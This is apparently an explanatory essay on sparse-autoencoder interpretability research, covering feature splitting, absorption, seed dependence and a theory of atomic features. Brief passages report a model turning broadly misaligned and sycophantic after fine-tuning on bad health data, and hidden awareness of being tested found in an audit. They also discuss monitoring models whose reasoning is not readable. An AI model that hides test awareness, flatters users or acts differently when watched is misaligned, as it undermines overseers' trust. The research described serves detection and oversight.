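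Google DeepMind has continued some work on SAEs. Nine months after deciding to cut back on them, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an open set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models. The set includes SAEs and skip-transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that models what a layer computes, and is meant to support researchers outside the company. Smith and Nanda have also jointly supervised a project that uses SAEs.

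Shah and Farquhar say a key goal of their interpretability research is to prepare for models without a readable chain of thought. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and Chughtai (2026) studied a model that does more of its computation in continuous numbers instead of text. By a first, naive count, it did 28.6 times as much serial computation between interpretable states as the corresponding Gemma 4 model, but they found the two models similarly easy to monitor. If later models become harder to monitor, researchers will lose reading the chain of thought as one of the simplest methods SAEs now compete with, and may have more reason to return to SAEs or something like them.

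Anthropic continues to develop SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a report from its fellows programme on a variant called turn-averaged SAEs, and the report said SAEs had become "a valuable tool". Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as informal, preliminary results. Another of its methods, natural language autoencoders, revealed unspoken awareness of being tested during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from May and June. The company's stated ambition has been closer to the realist hope than Google DeepMind's is now. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

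OpenAI researchers have used SAEs to look for the causes of bad behaviour, and first found a "misaligned persona" latent in GPT-4o. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, then developed a way to search a dictionary for latents that cause a particular behaviour. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. To find which latents had made misaligned answers more likely, they collected one acceptable and one misaligned answer from the model for each of 35 prompts.

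Removing each latent in turn would have been too expensive, since their SAEs typically have 2 million. They estimated the effect of each one instead:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation vector over many prompts. The vector g describes how small changes in a would affect the loss on the answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. The score δ estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along d were replaced by its average. It is large when the activation along d is unusually high and makes the answer more probable. The researchers averaged the scores over tokens, subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one, and averaged the differences over prompts.

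They tested the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering with them, and many increased or reduced misalignment. A second experiment used a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The top latent was the same in both experiments. It responded to heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in the first experiment and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second.

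None of this required a canonical dictionary. The score uses only the SAE's list of directions, not its encoder, and the list supplies candidates for the steering test. Researchers might overlook a cause if a latent is missing or compound, but the causes they did find would still be valid. However, the experiments compared different ways of choosing latents, not SAEs with a direction taken from a pair of prompts, so they don't address Google DeepMind's point about simpler methods. They also date from December 2025, and a month later *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) presented another OpenAI method for finding unexpected misbehaviour, which uses reasoning models to study how users respond.

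### Evidence about SAEs, or about costs and opportunities

The three companies disagree less about SAEs than readers might conclude from their publications. OpenAI uses SAEs to search for unknown causes of misbehaviour, which is close to the use Google DeepMind recommends in its verdict. The companies differ mainly in how much effort they think this use deserves, and that depends on more than how well SAEs work.

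Google DeepMind gave several reasons for its change that have little to do with the quality of SAE dictionaries. Models had begun to show behaviours such as awareness of being tested, which gave interpretability researchers new problems to work on. The team thought it was much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs, because fewer people had explored reasoning models. It wanted results within about ten years and gave extra weight to the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years. A team with more time could accept the same experimental results and keep working on SAEs.

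Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full time on SAEs and similar methods. With that many already at work, another researcher might achieve more elsewhere even if SAEs were a good method. The effort needed to use SAEs also differs between companies. The December post says that researchers who already have trained dictionaries and can easily trace circuits with them should treat them as standard tools. Anthropic may therefore be right to keep using SAEs even if Google DeepMind is right not to build its research around them.

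The experiments behind the decision are evidence about SAEs, and anyone who has already counted them should not count the decision as more evidence of the same kind. The decision may deserve a little extra weight because the team had invested heavily in SAEs and had reason to defend them. The team also denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. But the team doubted canonical features before it ran its test, and the test was not designed to settle whether they exist. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAE research if there were significant progress on the core flaws.

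## Evidence that dictionaries are not unique, complete or atomic

If a dictionary is not canonical, either the model has no canonical set of features or SAE training has failed to find one. Experiments on real models can rarely separate these explanations, because nobody knows a real model's true features. Toy data can help because researchers choose its features. If an SAE gets those features wrong, the method is at fault, so a similar error in a real model is poor evidence that no canonical set exists.

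### What larger dictionaries add

A larger dictionary may contain information that a smaller one missed, or it may describe the same information in more detail. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to distinguish these cases. They applied it to eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and to two dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

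An SAE's reconstruction is the sum of its latents' contributions, so a researcher can add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, and the team called it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the sum now counts it twice. The team called latents of this second kind reconstruction latents. They can replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE but should not be added alongside them.

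Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the team classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 in GPT-2 or below 0.4 in Gemma. The team chose these thresholds after looking at how similarity related to the change in error.

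By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

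The threshold can misclassify compound latents. An equal mix of two latents at right angles has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. An equal mix of three such latents has a similarity of about 0.58 to each, so it counts as novel even though it contains nothing new. This probably isn't the usual case, since latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error.

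Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, which a realist would expect. If a model has tens of thousands of features, a dictionary with 768 latents cannot include them all. Across the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as size increased, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The first doubling reduced the error by 18% and the last by 6%. These results are consistent with either a long, finite list of features that SAEs are slowly completing or an endless one. The experiment did not include a dictionary as large as the one Templeton and colleagues trained, which had 34 million entries, so it can't rule out that a much larger dictionary would be complete.

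### Why sparsity rewards compound latents

Some reconstruction latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if separate latents had merged. Feature splitting alone would not produce this, because it replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones.

The earlier example of three colours and three shapes, from Leask and colleagues, shows why this happens. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction at right angles to the others, and every input has one colour and one shape, both with strength 1. Both dictionaries below can reconstruct every input perfectly.

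| Dictionary | Number of latents | Active on a blue square | L0 | Sum of activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate colours and shapes | 6 | "blue" and "square" | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per coloured shape | 9 | "blue square" | 1 | about 1.41 |

The compound latent points halfway between blue and square, so it needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41) to reach the same point. An L1 penalty therefore favours the nine compound latents, as it favoured "French tennis" over separate latents for tennis and France.

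The compound dictionary needs more entries, and the difference grows quickly. Twenty colours and twenty shapes require 40 separate latents or 400 compound ones. A small dictionary has no room for every combination, but a large one may have room for at least the common ones. Colour and shape don't need to be related for a dictionary to learn compounds, because in the example the loss is lower with compounds even when every combination is equally common.

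The example assumes that the network has six basic features, so composition can occur even in a model with a canonical set. Finding compound latents in a real dictionary therefore does not show that the model lacks a canonical set.

### Breaking latents into parts

To find out whether real latents are compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE takes each latent's direction as a data point and is trained to reconstruct it from a few entries in its own dictionary, called meta-latents. For the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, which represented each latent with about four meta-latents on average.

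The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Other results were less tidy, such as the latent for the Android operating system, which broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

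The team then gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, the labels of the meta-latents for one latent and asked it to pick the right latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the meta-latents are related to the latent. However, the four wrong descriptions came from random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. A model can use "Scientists" and "Germany" to pick Einstein from a list that also contains rugby and Android, but this doesn't show that the Einstein latent is nothing more than those parts.

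The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions. Some of the rest may be specific to each latent. Paul Ehrlich, the immunologist, was also a famous German scientist whose surname starts with E, so a model that can tell him from Einstein probably represents something about Einstein beyond those labels. The meta-SAE may also have been too small or too sparse to find all the parts, and some of the unexplained variance could be noise from training the original SAE.

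Another reason the 55% does not prove composition is that a model's features do not have to be at right angles, and related features may have similar directions. Einstein could be a basic feature of the model whose direction is close to those for science and Germany, and a meta-SAE could still rebuild part of it from those directions. To tell whether Einstein is a basic feature or a composite, researchers would need to know how later layers use its direction, for instance whether they respond to it as a whole or only to its parts.

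I think the results make it likely that many latents in large dictionaries are compounds, but they don't establish how many. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and replacing them with those latents made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. This supports the view that the larger dictionary partly recombines what the smaller one contains. Nothing shows that the meta-latents are themselves atomic, though a realist could argue that latents that break into readable parts suggest there are more basic parts to find.

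### Feature absorption

Feature splitting is often harmless. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with capital "L". Someone looking for all tokens that start with the letter can use both. Absorption causes more trouble because the general latent appears to work but fails to activate on some tokens it should cover, and these gaps are hard to predict.

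The team studied spelling because it is easy to check. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of words such as "dog", recorded the activations at each word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then looked for the latent most similar to each probe.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every S word and no others. But it was inactive on "short", although a probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

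The team suspected that latent 1085 also carried the spelling information. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually would. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's choice of first letter much more than removing any other latent did. This effect almost disappeared when the team first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe. The model therefore seemed to be using the "starts with S" part of the latent, even though the latent's obvious label would be "short".

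Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with toy data containing four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The team then changed the data so that feature 1, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only together with feature 0, present on 25%. This is the same relationship as between "short" and "starts with S", because every instance of the word "short" starts with S. The SAE now learned these latents for the pair:

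| Latent | When it is active | What it adds to the reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General latent | Feature 0 is present without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| Specific latent | Feature 1 is present | Feature 0 and feature 1 together |

The reconstruction is still perfect. With one latent for each true feature, the pair would contribute 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the average number of active latents. With absorption it contributes 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, because only one latent is active when both features are present. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

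This case clearly shows a fault in the method. The true features exist and the SAE has exactly the right number of latents, yet it still learns a compound one, so a different dictionary size would not have helped. In Gemma, the probe and removal experiments also provide evidence that the model has a "starts with S" direction, which the dictionary represents incompletely.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested, including hundreds released by others. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The team counted a case only when the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling, so the true rate is probably higher than the measured rate. Later designs such as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, are intended to reduce absorption.

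### The most active latents are not the cleanest

Some latents contribute far more to an SAE's reconstructions than others, but an average over the whole dictionary gives them all equal weight. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed judging SAEs by whether their latents form a set of "atomic interpretable units", basic units people can use to explain a model's behaviour. They derived five requirements: each latent should represent one concept, each concept should have one latent, no concept should be missing, no latent should be unused, and only a few latents should be active on any input.

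Researchers evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked the latents in each by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. To test whether a latent represented one concept, they had a language model label it in the usual way. They then showed a language model three texts on which the latent had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank them by activation using only the label. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

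The order was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small, and about a third of SAEs did not show it. It was larger for TopK SAEs (5.1 points) and for BatchTopK (5.9 points), a variant that applies the limit on active latents across a batch of inputs. Two other designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant gap. Still, someone using an SAE to explain a model's output will mostly look at dominant latents, so these should ideally be the most reliable.

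Dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate each other. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent.

Some of these pairs seem to be a single feature that the SAE has divided by context, which the paper calls feature sharding. In a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. The first was active 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the test word "aim" more likely by a similar amount.

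Sharding differs from absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role and also represents something of its own. In 21.5% of all latent pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents were active in largely separate places, as in sharding. In 15.3%, one was active almost only where the other was.

These results count against current dictionaries more than against the existence of canonical features. Zhang and Wang also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, where the dominant latents were again less likely to stay within one concept. But what counts as one concept depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses. "The" and "whose" are both determiners, so a single latent for both would pass a test at that level but fail a more detailed one. The framework can measure a dictionary against a chosen set of concepts but can't identify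 which set the model uses.

### Different random starts give different dictionaries

The most direct test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for one layer of Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights.

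The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to match latents between the two dictionaries. They used an algorithm that gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

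Two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the latents without a match were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of just 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. One training run can evidently miss features that another finds, so seed dependence is also evidence of incompleteness.

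Other experiments found much more agreement. Leask and colleagues reported that 94% of latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared.

| Experiment | Model | Dictionary size | What counts as a match | Latents with a match |
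| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Same size in each pair | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | About 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder similarity of at least 0.7, same partner | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Encoder and decoder similarity of at least 0.7, same partner | 30% |

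The rows differ in too many ways to give a single estimate of seed dependence. The type of SAE seems to matter a lot. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than with TopK SAEs, and the 94% figure also comes from the ReLU and L1 type. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Pairing latents one to one gave similar results to matching each latent with its nearest neighbour.

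Gerasimov and colleagues also found that instability depends on the type of SAE. In their main TopK setting, 9.8% of latents were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, compared with 0.3% in a ReLU SAE with similar sparsity. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83.3%, compared with 89.2% for TopK). At least some of the instability must come from the method, because a lack of canonical features in the model would not explain why instability depends so strongly on the SAE's activation function.

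But agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is right, because every run could make the same mistake. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are the type in which Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in toy data.

### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents' labels were also more superficial. About 39% of them mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word), compared with 11% for stable latents.

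With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, which suggests that stability reflects something the model has learned. Many latents in the control still received labels with high scores.

The directions of individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from one run to another, but as a group they lay mostly in the same part of the activation space in every run. Similarly, the two pairs of directions in the earlier map example don't match, but both cover the whole map.

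Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 features with generic directions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. They found the plane too, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All 100 features were real in the sense that they generated the data, so the SAEs' disagreement about the 20 did not mean that there was nothing to find. A further analysis, which grouped inputs with one active unstable latent, partly recovered those 20 features.

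The researchers say this is one possible mechanism and that they haven't shown it explains every unstable latent in real models. It is also unclear what the model represents in those regions. It may have particular features there that SAEs struggle to separate, or it may use the region as a whole and have no preferred directions within it. The first possibility would be a limitation of SAEs, while the second would mean that no list of individual directions is uniquely correct.

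### Even a fixed dictionary can be ambiguous

Even if every training run returned the same directions, the latents' activations might differ. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input.

A dictionary can describe the same point in two equally sparse ways. Suppose its directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The point (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and it is also the third plus the fourth. Both descriptions use two latents, so a limit on the number of active latents does not favour either one. An L1 penalty would favour the second description, because its activations sum to 2 instead of 2.8, but this does not make it a better account of what the model represents.

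Nelson and colleagues showed that the ambiguity nearly disappears if latents that occur together have distinct enough directions and the data contain enough different combinations of latents. They also changed the design and training of TopK SAEs, for example by allowing negative activations, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The new SAEs were more stable and had lower reconstruction error. This is further evidence that some of the instability comes from the method, but it only concerns whether SAEs agree with one another. The researchers point out that agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true features, and that they had no way to check the latents against those features.

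### When a single direction may be the wrong unit

None of the experiments so far rules out a canonical set of directions. Concepts that vary continuously, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, give a stronger reason to doubt that one exists. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) cite growing evidence that many concepts lie on shapes like this circle, called manifolds, instead of having one direction each.

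An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. A small group of latents can span the whole shape, or many latents can each cover one stretch of it. For a circle, one dictionary might have two latents that span the circle's plane and together give any position on it. Another might have twelve latents for twelve short arcs, and a third might have twenty. Each arc latent may look like a clear, narrow feature, but a larger dictionary could keep dividing the circle without reaching a natural stopping point.

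As Bricken and colleagues had suggested, this would explain some feature splitting without any fault in training. It would also explain some seed dependence. Peng and colleagues offer the opposite explanation, that a model made of atomic features would also produce dictionaries that vary with size and seed. Differences between dictionaries therefore don't show which explanation is correct.

If a circle has no single correct list of latents, better training cannot produce one. Two SAEs that divide the circle differently may still represent the same circle, so Bhalla and colleagues suggest searching for groups of latents that belong together. There might be a canonical set of such groups even where there is no canonical set of single directions.

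## The case that stable atomic features exist

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that SAE dictionaries trained on a model with a fixed set of features would still vary with dictionary size and training data if they were too small to hold every feature. They assumed that atomic features exist, proved what SAEs should then learn, and tested the predictions on two real models. They also released computer-checkable versions of their proofs, so the open questions are mostly about the assumptions and the tests.

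### What the theory assumes

The theory starts from a single postulate. Every activation vector f(x) is exactly a sum of atomic directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input x:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here M is the number of atoms. The strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero on any input. This is Elhage and colleagues' picture of superposition, plus a strict limit on how many features can be active at once.

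It should also be possible to read the features back from the vector. Given a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, f(x) alone should reveal that the text is about tennis, mentions Nadal and describes an event in England. A model with more atoms than dimensions can't offer this for arbitrary directions, so the postulate requires well-behaved ones. For any list of weights v on up to 2K directions,

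‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where A is the matrix of atomic directions and γ is a fixed positive number. This means that no small group of directions can cancel out. If two descriptions with K active atoms gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2K directions that cancel, which the condition forbids. Each vector therefore has only one such description. The earlier dictionary that described the point (1.4, 1.4) in two equally sparse ways breaks this rule.

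The condition still allows a very large number of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish the claim that a layer stores features as directions from the claim that the next layer can read them with linear operations. Even if both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

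But the condition excludes some plausible models. Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features in a single plane of their synthetic data, and any three directions in a plane can cancel out. They suspect that real models contain groups like this, and the postulate is false for any that do. Nelson and colleagues provide some evidence for the postulate. Their SAEs learned dictionaries that satisfied an approximate version of the condition, but they checked it only for combinations of latents that occurred in the data.

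### Why the atoms would be unique

Earlier mathematical work had shown that, with sufficiently varied data, only one dictionary of size M describes the data exactly with at most K active entries. Peng and colleagues extended this to rivals of other sizes. They call a rival dictionary efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has the same number of entries as the atomic dictionary and the same limit on how many are active.
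- It has a lower limit on how many entries are active, whatever its size.
- It has fewer entries, and its limit is less than twice the atomic dictionary's.

If a model's features are "rich", the atomic dictionary is provably the only efficient, well-behaved dictionary that describes every activation vector exactly. Suppose such a model has a million atoms and uses at most 50 at a time. No other dictionary of any size could describe every vector exactly with at most 49 entries at a time, and one with 999,999 entries would need at least 100 of them on some input.

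For almost every choice of atomic directions, the cost of a smaller dictionary is even higher. If the model has d dimensions and the rival has M′ entries (fewer than M but more than d), then on some input the rival must use at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

entries. In a model with 3,072 dimensions, removing 10% of the dictionary would push this number to at least 309.

The earlier "sidewalktree" example gives the intuition. Here "nosidewalk" is the second invented word, which subtracts the sidewalk.

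| Scene | With "tree" and "sidewalk" | With "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree beside a sidewalk | Two words | One word |
| Tree alone | One word | Two words |
| Sidewalk alone | One word | Impossible without another new word |

Someone could instead describe every scene in the table with one word by keeping "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The theorem excludes this solution because features vary in strength. A single "sidewalktree" direction fixes the ratio of tree to sidewalk, so it can't describe both scenes with many trees and little sidewalk and scenes with the reverse.

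This argument requires the data to be rich, meaning that every group of K features occurs with enough different mixtures of strengths that no finite set of lower-dimensional slices contains all the mixtures. The coloured-shapes example is not rich, because every colour and shape has a strength of 1 and no input has two colours. This is why nine compound latents could describe it with only one active at a time.

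Real features may also fail the richness condition, which requires every combination of features to occur. For example, no word starts with both A and B, so a model with a feature for each initial letter fails it. The uniqueness theorem then doesn't guarantee that the model's features are unique, though they may be unique for other reasons.

### What a dictionary that is too small should learn

No one has trained an exact dictionary with room for every atom. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small and only approximate the activations. An earlier version of their theory, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, called this result a stability principle.

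Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common ones. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer atoms meet the condition too. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms that smaller ones found and add less common ones.

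This would explain much of the variation between dictionaries. An SAE trained on medical texts and one trained on legal texts would each find the atoms common in its own training data, so their dictionaries would differ but share the atoms common in both. Many of the remaining differences would come from latents that represent mixtures of atoms, which the paper calls molecules.

The result requires the SAE to have the right limit K and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires that no two atoms always occur together and that the strengths of atoms vary smoothly. Finally, the proof assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, which seems unlikely for inputs that range from a single word to a long passage.

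The guarantee is also weak. If the second most common atom is a quarter as common as the most common one, the third a ninth, and so on, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of dictionary size. Making the dictionary 32 times larger would guarantee recovery of fewer than six times as many atoms. SAEs did much better than this in simulations with known atoms, although limiting active latents to far fewer than the true K made their activations less consistent across sizes.

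### How a parent feature could vanish and return

Feature splitting seems to contradict the recovery principle, because a broad latent in a small dictionary can disappear from a larger one. Peng and colleagues explain this with a model that has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", where "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. What an SAE learns depends on how many entries it can spare for the family:

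| Entries available | What the latents represent | Is any latent active for all pets? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | Yes |
| 2 | "Pet" plus "cat"; "pet" plus "dog" | No |
| 3 | "Pet"; "cat"; "dog" | Yes |

Researchers who compared only the first two rows would conclude that larger dictionaries lose broad features. The theory predicts that "pet" will return if the dictionary keeps growing and its limit on active latents is high enough. A limit that is too low also favours the dictionary in the second row, because that dictionary needs only one latent for each pet.

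For families like this, a separate theorem guarantees that a large enough dictionary recovers when each feature is active, but not its exact direction. Suppose a parent feature has strength zₚ and direction aₚ, and its child has strength z_c and direction a_c. For any number λ,

zₚaₚ + z_c a_c = (zₚ + λz_c)aₚ + z_c(a_c − λaₚ)

so the same vector has many descriptions. If λ = −1 and the two strengths are always equal, the parent's new strength is zero whenever the child is active, and the child's new direction includes the parent. This is exactly feature absorption. Peng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which would make the parent's new strength negative. For yes-or-no properties such as spelling, where the strengths may hardly vary, this assumption is questionable.

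### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts. The team trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, each twice the size of the last. They raised the number of active latents, k, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest.

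The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary would also appear in every larger one. The team paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the two decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

| Dictionary size | Persistent latents, Gemini | Persistent latents, Nemotron |
| --- | --- | --- |
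| 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

The number of persistent latents grew with dictionary size, as the theory predicts. Their share was highest at 4,096 and much lower at 32,768, even though latents at that size needed a match in only two larger dictionaries to count as persistent. The lower share is consistent with the theory, which allows many of a dictionary's rarer latents to be compounds. When the team compared activations instead, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the shares at 4,096 were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

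The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different data would share features. The team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, such as datasets that draw on Wikipedia and datasets that don't. With the same 0.7 threshold for directions, 26% to 59% of the latents in one SAE had a match in another. For principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most, the share was at most 15% and the median was 1%. However, all but two pairs of collections had datasets in common. The exceptions were Wikipedia against non-Wikipedia and the two parts of a random division of the same datasets.

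The third prediction was that large dictionaries would recover both parents and children. The team looked for latents that could identify first letters and two-letter prefixes, countries and continents, and groups of species from kingdom to genus. They chose the best latent for each category on one half of the data and tested it on the other. At every level, average accuracy was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some of this improvement may come from having more latents to choose from. No SAE of any size reliably detected a city's continent until the team embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the city's name.

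Some parent features did vanish and return. In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". This share fell to 24% in the dictionary of 2,048 latents and rose to 95% in the dictionary of 131,072.

But this pattern disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k of 128 as the largest. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from setting k too low. This fits the theory, but it means the experiment doesn't show that a larger dictionary alone brings back a lost feature. The comparison with equal k also used only five of the nine sizes, so it could have missed a dip at 2,048.

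### Whether another explanation fits the results

The uniqueness theorem assumes the postulate, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers might doubt the postulate because the theorem's conclusion is so strong. The tests support atomic features only to the extent that their results would be surprising if the features didn't exist.

Principal components are a weak baseline. When the data vary by similar amounts along two directions, a small change in the data can rotate the components that describe them, so the components would often differ between collections anyway. The comparison shows that SAEs are more consistent than another common way of finding directions, but not that they are more consistent than they would be if, for example, the model arranged its concepts on curved shapes.

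The recovery principle makes a more specific prediction, that common features should persist most often. At SAE sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, in a randomly chosen pair of one persistent and one non-persistent latent, the persistent one is more common about 80% to 92% of the time. But common latents also receive more training examples, so an SAE might learn them more consistently even if they were not atoms.

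The matching threshold is another weak point because a compound latent can exceed it, as in the stitching experiment. A latent that mixes two orthogonal atoms with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would count as a match for the first atom, so a persistent latent could be an atom in one dictionary and a compound in another. The team also tried a stricter rule that excluded any latent with more than one possible partner. The shares across datasets barely changed, ranging from 25% to 57%, but this rule would still accept the uneven mixture.

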